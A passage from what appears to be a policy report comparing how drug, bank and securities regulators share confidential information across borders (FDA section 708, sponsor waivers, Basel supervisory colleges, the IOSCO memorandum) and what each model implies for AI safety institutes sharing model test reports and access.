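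The trial summary doesn't reveal how the company makes the drug, so section 301(j) does not apply and the reviewer can use the regulation. The EMA has already supplied the written statement and commitment. An authorised official still has to find that disclosure would serve public health, which should be easy if the EMA is considering the same drug. The reviewer can then send the summary. The reviewer could also send it to a regulator that the Commissioner had never certified, as long as that regulator had supplied the same statement and commitment.

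The factory report may contain trade secrets, such as mixing times and temperatures, alongside ordinary observations about dirty equipment. The FDA can share the report under the regulation, as it can the trial summary, if it blacks out the trade secrets. It needs section 708(c) to send the full version. The EMA qualifies to receive that version because it has a certificate and its 2017 commitment contains the assurances required for inspection reports. An uncertified regulator could receive only the blacked-out copy.

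The FDA could not share the production method under section 708(c), because the method came from the application rather than an inspection and the FDA has no reason to think the drug dangerous. Reviewing the drug together might be very useful, but section 708(c), unlike the regulation, does not allow sharing on general public health grounds. The FDA would have to ask the company for consent or, if the work qualified as joint review or training, invite an EMA scientist to read the material on FDA premises.

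The answer could change if trial participants began to suffer liver failure and the FDA suspected an impurity from one production step. If the FDA had reasonable grounds to believe that the drug could do serious harm, it could describe the step to the EMA as a warning, even though neither regulator had approved the drug.

Whether the FDA can share a trade secret therefore seems to depend on the kind of record it appears in, not on how valuable it is. If the same mixing temperature appeared in both the factory report and the application, the statute's wording would apparently let the FDA send the EMA the page from the report but not the page from the application. The Pediatric Cluster's practice of leaving trade secrets out of the FDA's chemistry reviews fits this reading, since a chemistry review is not an inspection record and is usually not a warning.

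The EMA will often already have the production method, because the company has applied there too. The restriction matters more when the company has applied only in the United States, or when reviewers suspect that it has told the two agencies different things.

### Protecting what foreign regulators send

A foreign regulator that sends information to the FDA has the opposite worry, that an American will request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 20.89 already gave some protection. If a foreign agency voluntarily shares a company's secrets as part of cooperative work, the FDA can withhold them to the same extent as if the company had submitted them directly. But this may not protect a tip that something looks wrong at a factory, because the tip may contain no company secrets.

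Section 708(b), also added in 2012, lets the FDA withhold drug information that a foreign government agency supplied voluntarily on condition that it not be made public, provided a written agreement covers it. The information must concern an inspection, an investigation or the possible need for one, or a drug that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The subsection removes the FDA's duty to release the information but doesn't itself forbid release, so the foreign agency depends on the FDA's written promise and the other statutes to keep it confidential.

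The agreement is also supposed to specify how long the protection lasts, and if it gives no date, the protection expires after 36 months. Once the protection expires, a trade secret would still be exempt from disclosure under the ordinary rules, but a tip might not be, so a regulator that expects a long investigation should insist on a date. Even while the protection lasts, Section 708 does not let officials withhold information from Congress, or information that a US court has ordered them to disclose.

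### Full inspection reports from 2017

The EU did not benefit from the statute for five years. Sharing became urgent because of a separate agreement in March 2017, under which the United States and the EU would rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. According to the Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union*, each side would inspect plants in the other's territory only in exceptional circumstances. A regulator that doesn't inspect a plant itself needs to know what the other side's inspectors saw, and the passages blacked out of the inspection reports concerned production itself.

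The Commissioner certified the EMA and the European Commission's health department that August, and the FDA could then send them the reports in full.

The statute refers to certifying a "government", but the FDA certifies individual agencies. Britain's medicines regulator signed its commitment to the FDA (2017) within months, and agreed to protect FDA information that reached it through the EMA as if it had come directly. The FDA's *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment* records a separate certification for Britain's regulator of veterinary medicines. The FDA has a similar text with Portugal's food and veterinary authority. Certifying each agency separately is slow, but it means the Commissioner vouches for the office that will hold the files rather than for every ministry in a country.

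The gateway's effect is harder to measure because section 708 does not require the FDA to publish how many reports it sends, or to tell companies when it sends them. The main argument for the gateway is that regulators no longer have to make some inspection visits, but that is due in large part to the inspection agreement.

### What a gateway for AI institutes would have to contain

An American AI institute would start from a better legal position than the FDA did. Section 301(j) covers only information that officials acquire under particular provisions of the drug Act, so it would not apply to a report on an AI model. The Trade Secrets Act would apply, but it allows any disclosure that is validly authorised. The harder obstacle may be the institute's agreement with the developer. A new statute would have to state whether the institute could share information it had promised the developer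 not to share. If the statute overrode such promises, developers that now cooperate voluntarily might stop.

The test report in institute B's first request is most like a factory inspection report. But if Congress copied the statute's conditions for sharing inspection reports word for word, B usually wouldn't meet them, because most institutes have no legal power to obtain such information themselves. Congress could instead require that the developer had already given B access to the same model. Sharing would then still save work without exposing the developer to anyone new. Congress would also have to replace "civil regulatory purposes", since most institutes don't regulate anyone. A workable substitute might let B use the report only to evaluate the safety of models and bar it from passing the report to intelligence agencies or to ministries that support domestic AI companies.

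The drafters would have to choose between allowing only warnings and allowing routine exchange of transcripts and technical documents. A clause modelled on the dangerous-drug case would let A warn B that a model seemed likely to help someone build a weapon, and share the transcripts as evidence. It would not let the two institutes compare their methods on a model that seemed safe. The drafters would also need to leave out the emergency provision. Publishing a vaccine recipe in a pandemic could save lives, but publishing a transcript that shows how to defeat a model's safeguards could make an emergency worse.

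Giving B access to the unreleased model would need a different kind of law. Section 708(c) permits an official to share information that the agency has, but an institute that tests a model through the developer's login does not have the model itself. The law would have to require the developer to give B access, or give A the right to bring B's staff into its own tests.

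## The owner's consent: sponsor waivers

When section 708(c) does not let the FDA share a trade secret, the agency can still ask the company for permission. Consent removes the legal bar because the secrecy exists for the owner's benefit. The owner can waive it for a single recipient, so a company can let the FDA share a trade secret with Canada's regulator without releasing it to competitors.

### Where the rules call for consent

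The FDA can often share confidential commercial information on public health grounds without asking the company. But it needs "express written authorization" before sending trade secrets abroad, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. The FDA's drug centre also needs the holder's written agreement to give a trade secret to a US federal agency outside the health department. Even with consent to share a trade secret abroad, the FDA still needs the foreign agency's promise of secrecy.

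The FDA's 2000 rule on international organisations does not require the owner's consent, although its summary in the Federal Register says consent is expected "in almost all instances". Commenters asked the FDA to make consent a requirement, but the agency refused. It pointed to companies that might have committed deliberate fraud, and to findings from its own investigations that a foreign government could use. A company that had deceived the FDA would be unlikely to let it share that information.

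### The wording of a waiver

The FDA publishes a model letter for the company that owns the information to copy onto its letterhead. The company fills in the product, the application number and the foreign agency or international organisation receiving the information. It authorises sharing solely for a purpose that it states, and lets the FDA send the material without deleting trade secrets. It also agrees to hold the FDA harmless for any injury that the sharing causes. The person who signs confirms that they have authority to consent for the company, and sends the foreign agency a copy.

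The hold-harmless clause moves much of the risk to the company. A company can normally sue the FDA for improperly disclosing its information, but if it had signed this letter and the foreign agency leaked the file, it would probably struggle to recover anything from the FDA. The purpose clause limits what the company permits the FDA to do, but the foreign agency doesn't sign the letter, so the clause alone would not stop that agency from using the file for something else.

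Project Orbis, the joint review programme for cancer drugs, uses this letter. The FDA's *Project Orbis* page tells companies to write a separate letter for each agency and to state the purpose as the review of the drug's applications by the FDA and that agency. The letter allows them to share "any data or information" regarding the application. But it covers only one application, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, so a company that later seeks approval for a new use through Orbis must write again. *Oncology Center for Excellence (OCE) Regulatory Programs* (Kim, 2022) explains that the regulators also need confidentiality agreements with one another.

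These letters take time. The Tan Sheet's *FDA May Seek Industry's Blanket Consent For Trade Secret Info Release* reports that an FDA official told a public meeting the agency was looking for alternatives to asking for consent case by case. Blanket consent would reduce paperwork, but a company would be agreeing to share documents that did not exist yet. Orbis offers a modest version. A company can file letters for partner countries that are not reviewing its drug, so that the FDA can send those countries "minimally redacted reviews" if the company plans to apply there later.

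The owner can also send the documents itself. *Unlocking Efficiency Through Reliance*, from the European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, explains that companies may pass the EMA's assessment documents to regulators outside the EU. The EMA asks them to report what they have sent and to whom. Direct sharing by the company avoids the legal problem, but the receiving regulator has to trust that the company has left nothing out.

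### Parallel scientific advice

In *parallel scientific advice*, the company asks the regulators to talk to each other. It is developing a medicine and wants the EMA and the FDA to answer the same scientific questions at the same time, for example about what a trial should measure. The agencies drew up rules for a pilot in September 2004, according to EMEA and FDA's *General Principles EMEA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice Meetings* (2004). Thor, Vetter and colleagues (2023), in *EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice*, describe how it works now:

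1. The company emails both agencies a short request with its questions and its reasons for wanting joint advice. Both must accept. In 2020 this took 13 days on average.
2. The company prepares a full package of documents, which goes to both agencies. The clock starts when the EMA validates it, on average 67 days after acceptance.
3. The agencies study the package separately. Between days 30 and 34, the FDA sends the EMA its preliminary comments and the EMA sends the FDA a list of issues.
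4. Around day 35, the two agencies meet without the company. Each then gives the company preliminary feedback in writing.
5. Around day 65, all three meet for 90 minutes.
6. The EMA sends its final advice within ten days of that meeting, and the FDA sends its minutes within 30. The agencies don't promise to agree.

The company gives both agencies the same package, so they need to share few of its secrets with each other. They mainly exchange their opinions of the drug, and the company accepted this exchange when it asked for the procedure. The agencies still work under their confidentiality commitments, according to a webinar by the EMA and FDA (2022).

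Few companies use parallel advice. From 2017 to 2021 the agencies received 37 requests and accepted 26, of which companies completed 22. Of the 11 requests the agencies turned down, four came too early in the drug's development and four involved a medical device, which the EMA did not advise on in this programme at the time. Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues (2022), in *Considering Global Development*, looked at 42 products that both agencies had selected for faster development and found that only one had gone through parallel advice. Concern about confidentiality is probably not the main reason for the low use, since a company that wants to sell in both markets will show both agencies its data anyway. Thor and colleagues, who help run the programme, admit that neither the agencies nor the industry has promoted it widely.

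### Refusals, withdrawals and other people's secrets

Consent is simple when one company owns the whole file and wants every regulator to read it. But a company might apply for approval of a cancer drug in the United States and Australia, then refuse to sign the letter allowing the FDA to share its confidential information with the Australian regulator. The FDA could probably still send the unpublished trial data, but usually not the secret production method. The Australian regulator could ask the company for the method and hold up approval until it got an answer, but it would have no such leverage if the company had not applied in Australia.

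A company may also consent to sharing with only the regulators it prefers. The FDA encourages Orbis applicants to apply to all interested partners but lets the applicants decide. Under OPEN, the EMA's scheme, companies may suggest partner regulators for the EMA to consider. There can be innocent reasons for leaving a country out. Mulchan and Guy (2021), drawing on their experience at Roche, write in *Project Orbis* that a company needs enough staff, centrally and in each country, to handle several reviews at once. But a company could also leave out the regulator most likely to object to its drug, and the FDA would have trouble telling which reason applied.

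If the company withdraws its consent midway through a review, the foreign reviewers will still know what they have read. The model letter contains no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawal. Revoking it would presumably stop the FDA from sending further trade secrets, because the letter authorized the FDA to share them. What the foreign agency already has should stay protected, since its promise of secrecy, such as the Swiss regulator's commitment to the FDA, doesn't depend on the waiver. The bigger problem is that a company is most likely to withdraw when a review starts to go badly.

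Part of the file may belong to a supplier. For trade secrets, the regulation requires authorisation from the "submitter" of the information, while the model letter is written for its owner. These are usually the same company. But suppose a supplier has a secret recipe for a tablet's coating. If it sends the recipe straight to the FDA, it is both owner and submitter and must sign. If it gives the recipe to the drug company, which puts it in the application, the drug company becomes the submitter without owning the secret. The drug company's signature seems to be enough under the regulation, but a careful official would get both. Skerritt and colleagues propose that when the same drug company applies in another country, the FDA should black out only the parts of its reports that belong to somebody else. That would make the reports much more useful abroad, provided the FDA could tell who owned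 each passage.

The regulator's own analysis raises a different difficulty, because it is often mixed with the company's data. In the *assessment aid*, the main review document in Orbis, the company fills in its data and its position, and the FDA adds its assessment. The company doesn't own the FDA's opinion and can't veto it. Still, if the company refused consent and the FDA had to remove the trial results, a foreign reviewer would read criticism of numbers she could not see. With a broad waiver, the FDA doesn't have to separate the two, and the company agrees to let the FDA share an assessment it has not yet written. TGA's *Project Orbis* guidance says that the Australian regulator generally uses the document in place of its own evaluation report and will not give the company a copy.

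### Is consent enough?

Since consent solves so many legal problems, one could argue that regulators hardly need special statutes for sharing secrets:

1. The law keeps the information secret for the owner's benefit.
2. The owner can therefore show it to a chosen regulator without making it public.
3. Owners will usually agree, because they want their products approved quickly in several countries.
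4. If an owner refuses, the foreign regulator can demand the same information directly and withhold approval until it arrives.

On this view, the FDA only has to ask the owner for consent. The legal part of the argument is sound for a company's own data, though a company can't waive the privacy of its trial participants. There is also evidence that owners usually agree. The FDA obtained consent in almost every case where it shared commercial information in the 1990s, and it said in 2000 that the sharing had generally helped the owners get approval or marketing decisions. But this record covers only cases where the FDA did share, so it would leave out any where a company refused and the FDA dropped the matter.

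The argument is weakest when the information is bad news for the owner. When the FDA cannot approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a *complete response letter* explaining why. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025), the FDA historically did not publish such a letter unless it later approved the drug, because it treated even the existence of the application or the letter as sensitive commercial information. The agency has since begun to change this practice. A company that had received such a letter while its application was pending in Brazil would have an obvious reason to keep it from the Brazilian regulator. The regulator could demand the letter, but only if it suspected that one existed. If sharing depended entirely on consent, regulators would receive less information about the drugs they had more reason to worry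 about.

Defenders of consent can fairly reply that the company normally signs before it knows the result. Near the start of the process, an Orbis applicant authorises the FDA to share any information about its application, in the hope of faster approval. If the FDA's reviewers then find signs of liver damage, they can tell the partner agencies named in the letters without asking the company again. Mulchan and Guy report that in the first Orbis review, Merck obtained FDA approval for a cancer treatment three months faster, although one case can't establish that joint review was the cause.

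However, this works only for companies that join, and the programme favours drugs with strong results. The FDA picks applications partly for "impressive results", and Mulchan and Guy advise companies to look for simple study designs and results that are easy to interpret. A company with doubtful data is less likely to get the reward and has more to lose by consenting. Regulators therefore need some power to share information without consent, at least for dangerous products and suspected fraud.

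An AI developer would usually have less to gain from consenting than a drug company, because most AI institutes have no approval to offer. This may be changing in the United States. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, asserts in a request for government records that federal agencies are deciding which companies can release their products and which customers can use the most advanced models. If so, quicker clearance could reward consent much as quicker approval does for drugs, but the group was still asking for the legal basis and criteria for these decisions. A more modest reward would be avoiding a second round of testing, which the developer would not have to support if institute B accepted institute A's report. That would matter only to a developer that wanted B's assessment.

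For all three requests, A should ask for consent before it starts testing, when the developer doesn't yet know whether the results will embarrass it. A letter modelled on the FDA's could name B, limit the purpose to evaluating the model's safety, and cover the test report whatever it concluded. It should also set out what happens if the developer withdraws consent, which the FDA's letter does not. The transcripts and technical documents might need more than one signature, because a contractor may own some of the test questions and a supplier some of the technical details. For access to the unreleased model, consent is almost enough, because the developer can give B a login. But unlike a report B has already read, the login can be taken back, and the developer could cancel it as soon as B finds something alarming.

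## Bank supervision: information that belongs to the supervisor

Under US rules, the report that examiners write about a bank belongs to the examiners' agency. The agency can send it to a foreign supervisor without asking the bank, while the bank needs the agency's permission to show it to most outsiders. The bank therefore has no equivalent of the letter that a drug company can sign to let the FDA share the company's confidential information abroad.

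### What the supervisor owns

The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks and the US branches of foreign ones, calls this material *confidential supervisory information*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) defines it as nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains while supervising, investigating or taking action against a financial institution, plus anything derived from it. This includes examination reports, the examiners' ratings and their letters to the bank's managers. If a director copies a sentence from an examination report into board minutes, that sentence is still confidential supervisory information, even if the rest of the minutes are not.

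A supervisor's disclosure restrictions do not cover a bank's own copies of its business documents. In a proposal to rewrite its disclosure rules, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gives the example of a business plan. The copy on the bank's computer would be free of the OCC's restrictions, but an identical copy that the bank gave to its examiners would not. The Federal Reserve's current rules make the same distinction. A supervisor therefore controls its own file and its conclusions about the bank, but not the facts of the bank's business.

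Under the Federal Reserve's rules, all this information "remains the property of the Board", wherever it is. An older version of the Comptroller's rules described an examination report as loaned to the bank. The bank may show the report to its own staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors when it needs to. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) dropped the requirement to get approval before showing it to consultants and contractors, who must still agree in writing to protect it. The bank needs written permission from the Federal Reserve's general counsel to show it to almost anyone else.

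The rule applies even in court. A bank that receives a subpoena for an examination report must tell the Federal Reserve's general counsel and "respectfully decline" to produce it. The bank must keep declining even if a court orders it to hand over the report, unless the order comes from a federal court that gave the Federal Reserve a chance to object. Under the Comptroller's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), unauthorised disclosure may bring the penalties in section 641 of the criminal code, which covers theft of government property.

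The usual justification for this secrecy is candour. If the public learned that examiners doubted a bank's loans, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. Examiners who feared this would soften their criticism, and bankers would tell them less. The OCC accepts that argument but thinks its current rules go too far. For instance, a bank negotiating a merger may be unable to tell the other bank what its examiners have found, and the public can't easily judge how well the OCC supervises banks.

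The OCC's proposal, open for public comment until 5 October 2026, would let banks share the information without prior approval in six situations. For example, they could show it to a candidate for a senior job or a potential merger partner who had signed a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would also claim ownership only of information that it holds or that is still under its restrictions, and would remove the warning about criminal penalties. These changes would mostly affect what banks may do with the information. The OCC would keep its power to give it to foreign government agencies.

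### Sending a report to a foreign supervisor

Suppose a German bank has a branch in New York, and Federal Reserve examiners discover that the branch does not know who some of its customers are. Germany's supervisor would want to hear about this, since a large fine in New York would hurt the whole bank. The statutory gateway is section 3109 of title 12, in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with foreign supervisors*. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so the Trade Secrets Act does not stand in the way. The Federal Reserve has to do two things:

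1. It determines that the disclosure is appropriate and will not prejudice the interests of the United States.
2. It obtains, "to the extent necessary", the German supervisor's agreement to keep the information confidential as far as the law allows.

This is much simpler than the FDA's gateway for trade secrets. Nobody has to certify that Germany has a "demonstrated ability" to protect information, and it makes no difference whether a fact came from an inspection or an application. The statute does not require the Federal Reserve to ask the bank's permission or even notify it.

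Section 3109 also sets no limits on what the German supervisor may do with the report. The Federal Reserve's regulation, reprinted in BankersOnline's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors*, adds a requirement that the disclosure be appropriate for "bank supervisory or regulatory purposes". That requirement restricts only the Federal Reserve's reasons for sending the report, so any limit on its use in Germany would have to come from the agreement between the two supervisors.

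Only bank supervisors can use the gateway. A German prosecutor who wanted the same report would have to write to the Federal Reserve's general counsel. The prosecutor would have to state the purpose, explain why the bank or another source could not supply the information, and promise not to pass it on, and the general counsel could still refuse.

Since 2006 the statute has also protected information that foreign supervisors send to US ones. If the German supervisor sends the Federal Reserve a report on the parent bank, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get it, on two conditions. The German supervisor must have stated in writing, in good faith, that publication would break German law, and the Federal Reserve must have received the report under a memorandum of understanding or its own established procedures. Unlike the protection for foreign tips about drugs, this one has no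 default expiry date. But it does not prevent Congress from seeing the report, or a US court from ordering its disclosure in a case that the US government has brought.

### Home and host supervisors

In the example, Germany's supervisor is the *home supervisor*, which oversees the bank as a whole. The Federal Reserve is a *host supervisor*, which oversees the part in its own country. Each needs information from the other, because the host observes the local branch closely, while the home supervisor may learn that the parent bank is in trouble before the branch's managers do.

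The international standards for this relationship come from the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from many countries. Its Core Principles are not a treaty, but they carry some weight because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to assess countries (*Core Principles for effective banking supervision*, 2024). Under Principle 3 in *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), a supervisor that sends confidential information must take reasonable steps to determine that the recipient will keep it confidential and use it only for supervision. The recipient must use it only for that purpose and must not disclose it to third parties without the sender's permission. If a court or legislature compels disclosure, the recipient promptly tells the sender what it has to release.

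These principles address the recipient's use of information much more directly than the FDA and EMA commitments do, which limit use only for trade secrets from factory inspections. Principle 13 adds that a supervisor should, where possible, consult the authority that supplied information before acting on it, so that the action doesn't take that authority by surprise. If Germany suddenly restricted the bank because of what the Federal Reserve had reported, customers in New York might panic before the Federal Reserve was ready.

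Supervisors usually put such terms into bilateral memoranda. The Basel Committee's *Essential elements of a statement of cooperation between banking supervisors* (2001) was a response to countries that wanted a reference text for writing them. The committee's current guidelines describe a statement of cooperation as a promise of intent that need not be legally binding. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), it should meet three criteria:

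- *Materiality*: there is enough cross-border business, or will be, to justify the effort.
- *Equivalence*: the other country's law protects the information as well as one's own does.
- *Reliability*: the other authority can protect and share information in practice, judging by its record and by the credibility of its country's courts and politics.

The last criterion is the most useful and probably the most awkward to apply, because a supervisor may have to tell another country's supervisor that it does not trust that country's courts.

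### Supervisory colleges

A large bank can have a dozen or more host supervisors, so the home supervisor sets up a *supervisory college*, a standing group of the authorities that oversee the bank's various parts. The members compare their risk assessments, stress test results and plans for examining the bank. They may also share crisis plans. The college normally makes no decisions, and each member remains responsible for its own supervision.

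The Basel Committee admits that bigger colleges may share less. Some home supervisors therefore run two groups. A small "core" college discusses detailed and sensitive matters, such as how much cash the bank could raise in an emergency, and a "universal" college gives more hosts the general picture. This is sensible, but it may leave a small country outside the core even though the bank holds most of that country's deposits. In its guidelines, the Committee therefore asks the home supervisor to consider the bank's importance to the host country as well as the host country's importance to the bank.

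Like the drug regulators' Pediatric Cluster, a college relies mainly on bilateral memoranda. If two members lack a suitable memorandum, they can amend an existing one or sign a confidentiality agreement just for that college. Unlike the cluster, a college may let the bank attend some meetings to explain its strategy and answer questions.

Supervisors also inspect banks in each other's countries. Under the Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), the home supervisor first tells the host which office it wants to visit and why. The host can ask for an undertaking that the visitors will use what they learn only for specific supervisory purposes and, as far as the law allows, will not pass it on without the host's consent. The host can also send its own staff along. If local law protects customers' names, the host can examine the sensitive accounts itself, and both supervisors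 can then evaluate the results. As an exception, a home supervisor that finds a serious crime under its own law may have to inform its prosecutors at once, and under the guidelines it is expected only to tell the host what it intends to do.

### When nobody sees the whole bank

Much of this system is a response to failures. After bank failures in 1974 shook international markets, the governors of the main central banks concluded that national authorities needed to coordinate supervision better and created the body that became the Basel Committee, according to the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory*.

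Coordination still failed with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran it from London. No single supervisor oversaw the whole group, which made its huge frauds easier to hide. Several countries' supervisors formed a college for BCCI in the late 1980s, but they did not shut the bank until July 1991. Congress passed section 3109 five months later, in December 1991. In 1992 an official British inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham criticised the Bank of England's supervision of BCCI.

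BCCI shows that a gateway and regular meetings are not enough. If each member of a college sees only part of a bank and none is responsible for the whole, they can share their files faithfully and still miss the fraud. The current guidelines try to prevent this by making the home supervisor responsible for overseeing the entire group.

### Lawyers' advice and the supervisor

A bank may hesitate to share legal advice with its supervisor for reasons that have little to do with competitors. Suppose the German bank's American lawyers write a memo saying that the New York branch has probably broken the law. Attorney-client privilege normally lets the bank withhold the memo from people who sue it. Courts quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulators' Legal Authority to Compel the Production of Material* (2018) explain that the privilege is meant to encourage clients to tell their lawyers everything.

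However, a client can lose the privilege by showing the document to an outsider. Most American courts hold that giving it to the government waives the privilege towards everyone, according to the law firm K&L Gates. A bank that gave the memo to its examiners could then have to give it to angry customers too. A cautious bank would keep the memo to itself, and the examiners would have to find the problem on their own.

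Congress removed this danger for banks in section 1828(x) of title 12. Its opening words, quoted in Mondaq's *Dodd Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, cover information that "any person" submits to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision. The bank keeps its privilege against everyone else. The German bank can therefore give the memo to its home supervisor without losing the privilege in American courts, though a German court would presumably apply German law. Supervisors have privileges too, and the Federal Reserve's rules state that it does not waive its own by sharing confidential supervisory information.

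### If the test report belonged to the institute

If a law made institute A the owner of its test report on an unreleased model, just as the Federal Reserve owns an examination report, A would still need separate legal authority to send the report to institute B without the developer's consent. In banking, the agency's ownership mainly stops the bank from disclosing the report, while section 3109 lets the agency send it abroad. An American institute would need its own version of section 3109, written to override any promise of secrecy it had made to the developer. It could then share the report even if the developer objected.

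Under such a law, a developer could not block a damaging report by refusing or withdrawing consent, which is the main weakness of waivers. If Congress copied the bank rules fully, the developer could not publish the flattering parts of the report either. The developer might still benefit, because the same rules would make it harder for competitors and people suing the company to obtain the report.

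But a bank can't refuse an examination. The Basel principles expect a supervisor to have full access to a bank's staff and records, so a bank's candour is how much it volunteers during an examination that will happen anyway. Most AI institutes have no right to such access, so a developer that expected A's report to reach governments it distrusted could offer A an older model, supply fewer documents, or refuse the test. The ban on disclosure would also stop the developer from telling customers what A had found, and the developer might need A's permission to show the report to an outside specialist who could fix the problem. The OCC is now trying to loosen its rules because banks have made similar complaints.

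Institute ownership would therefore probably work best where testing is compulsory. If testing is voluntary, A would probably have to agree on the recipients with the developer beforehand, so ownership would add little to a waiver. A simpler inducement would be a law modelled on section 1828(x), which covers only banking authorities. A developer that expects lawsuits could then show A its lawyers' analysis of the model's risks without making it available to the people suing.

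The second request, for transcripts and technical documents, would be more contentious. Under a definition like the Federal Reserve's, the transcripts would belong to A because A created them by testing the model. A would also control its copies of the technical documents, although the developer could still do as it liked with its own. The developer might then have no say in whether A told B how the model was trained. It would have good reason to object, and A could reduce the objection by claiming ownership only of its own findings.

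The supervisors' rules on inspections abroad are more helpful for arranging access to the model than their rules on ownership, because owning a report about a bank does not provide access to the bank. B's staff could visit A and test the model alongside A's staff, with A alone running the most sensitive tests and both institutes evaluating the results. B would still need the developer's permission, however, whereas a home supervisor that visits a foreign branch already has authority over the parent bank.

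## Securities regulators: one memorandum with many signatories

Bank supervisors usually write a memorandum for each pair of authorities that oversee the same bank. Securities regulators, who police stock markets and the firms that trade on them, started out the same way. *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, published by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, lists separate arrangements with the Isle of Man from 1992, Indonesia from 1994 and Italy from 1997. Bank supervisors know which countries a bank operates in, so they know which authorities they need agreements with. But an insider trader can choose to trade from any country, including one whose regulator has no arrangement with the investigators.

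In May 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' worldwide association, produced a single agreement for all of them, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation*. A regulator that signs it can ask any other signatory for help. Linking 131 regulators to one another would take 8,515 bilateral memoranda.

The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 Years of Facilitating Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation*. It had 131 according to IOSCO's plans for 2026, and Belize joined that May. Signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 in 2006, according to IOSCO's annual report. There may have been fewer requests than exchanges, because one request could lead to several exchanges.

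Part of the growth in signatories came from pressure on members to sign. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reported in 2013 that members who had not signed would lose their votes, their places on policy committees and their right to nominate leaders. But members who want to sign can't always do so, because IOSCO first checks that an applicant's laws let it do what the memorandum describes.

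IOSCO published a more demanding version, the *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation*, in 2016. The older text remains in force, and two regulators use the enhanced version only if both have signed it. Regulators have been slow to sign the enhanced version. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. IOSCO has set up a working group to find out why more members don't apply. One likely reason is that many regulators would first need new powers from their parliaments.

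### A request from Spain to Malaysia

Suppose someone buys a large number of shares in a Spanish company through a Malaysian broker, two days before a takeover bid sends the price up. Spain's regulator knows which broker placed the order but not who the client was.

The Spanish regulator writes to the Malaysian regulator, describing the facts, the purpose of the investigation and the Spanish laws that the client may have broken. It must also explain what it wants and why that would help, share anything it knows about who holds the records, and mention any special precautions and the reason for any deadline. In an emergency it can telephone first and confirm in writing.

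Under the enhanced text, the Malaysian regulator acknowledges the request within seven working days. It may refuse on four grounds:

- Helping would break Malaysian law.
- Malaysia has already started a criminal case against the same people over the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges. Spain can overcome this objection by showing that it seeks a different kind of sanction.
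- The request does not follow the memorandum.
- Helping would be against the public or national interest.

The last ground could cover almost anything, but the Malaysian regulator has to explain a refusal. It can't refuse merely because the trade would have been legal in Malaysia.

If the Malaysian regulator agrees, it sends what it already has and uses its own legal powers to get the rest. Drug regulators under the FDA–EMA commitments mostly exchange files they already hold, but a securities regulator may have to collect new evidence for another regulator's case. The Malaysian regulator can make the broker and the bank produce records that identify the client and trace the money. Under the enhanced text it can also compel the client to appear for questioning, obtain auditors' working papers and, where its law allows, freeze the client's funds. Spanish officials may attend the interview if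 Malaysian law permits.

Some regulators can't obtain telephone and internet subscriber records, so the enhanced memorandum has two lists of signatories, and only those on the first list offer these records. This lets a regulator with fewer powers join without lowering the standard for everybody else.

Neither regulator needs the client's consent, and the memorandum gives the client no right to challenge the request. Asking the client for a waiver would not work, because a guilty client would refuse and then probably move the money.

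### Who else may see the records

Spain may use the records for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related ones. These include fining the client, helping prosecutors and bringing a related charge under the same laws. Proceedings can be public, so information that Malaysia supplied in confidence may be disclosed in open court. This is much looser than the rule for trade secrets in drug factory inspections, which the recipient may use only for civil regulatory purposes. The securities rule has to be looser, because a regulator that could never use the records as evidence would have little reason to ask for them.

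Spain's regulator needs Malaysia's consent to use the information for any other purpose, and the enhanced text requires that consent in writing. If the Spanish tax office wanted the same bank records for an unrelated case, the regulator would have to ask Malaysia first.

Spain may also pass the records to a self-regulatory organisation, such as a stock exchange that polices its own members, but must first make sure that the exchange can and will follow the same rules on secrecy and use. Because the exchange may also be a business, the 2002 text bars it from using the information for competitive advantage. If a court demands the records, Spain tells Malaysia before complying and claims whatever legal exemptions it can.

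Like the drug regulators' commitments, the two memoranda are not legally binding. However, the signatories state that no domestic secrecy law should prevent them from collecting and supplying the core trading records, and lawyers can check that claim in advance. A regulator may leave on 30 days' notice but must keep protecting the information it has received. IOSCO can also remove a signatory that has become unwilling or unable to comply. Removal would end that regulator's cooperation with every other member under the memorandum, which is a stronger threat than one partner could make alone. In October 2024 IOSCO introduced a handbook with timetables for handling such cases.

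### The American statute underneath

Section 24 of the Securities Exchange Act authorizes the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to share its files (U.S. Code, *Public availability of information*, 2024). Under section 24(c), the SEC can provide "all records" in its possession to recipients it has approved by rule, if the information is shown to be needed and the recipient gives assurances of confidentiality that the SEC considers appropriate.

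The section does not treat trade secrets as a separate class or require the SEC's chairman to certify a foreign government. The SEC's rule, *Access to nonpublic information* in the eCFR, accepts any foreign government or agency as a recipient, as well as bankruptcy trustees and bar associations. Most of the protection therefore depends on the SEC's judgement in each case.

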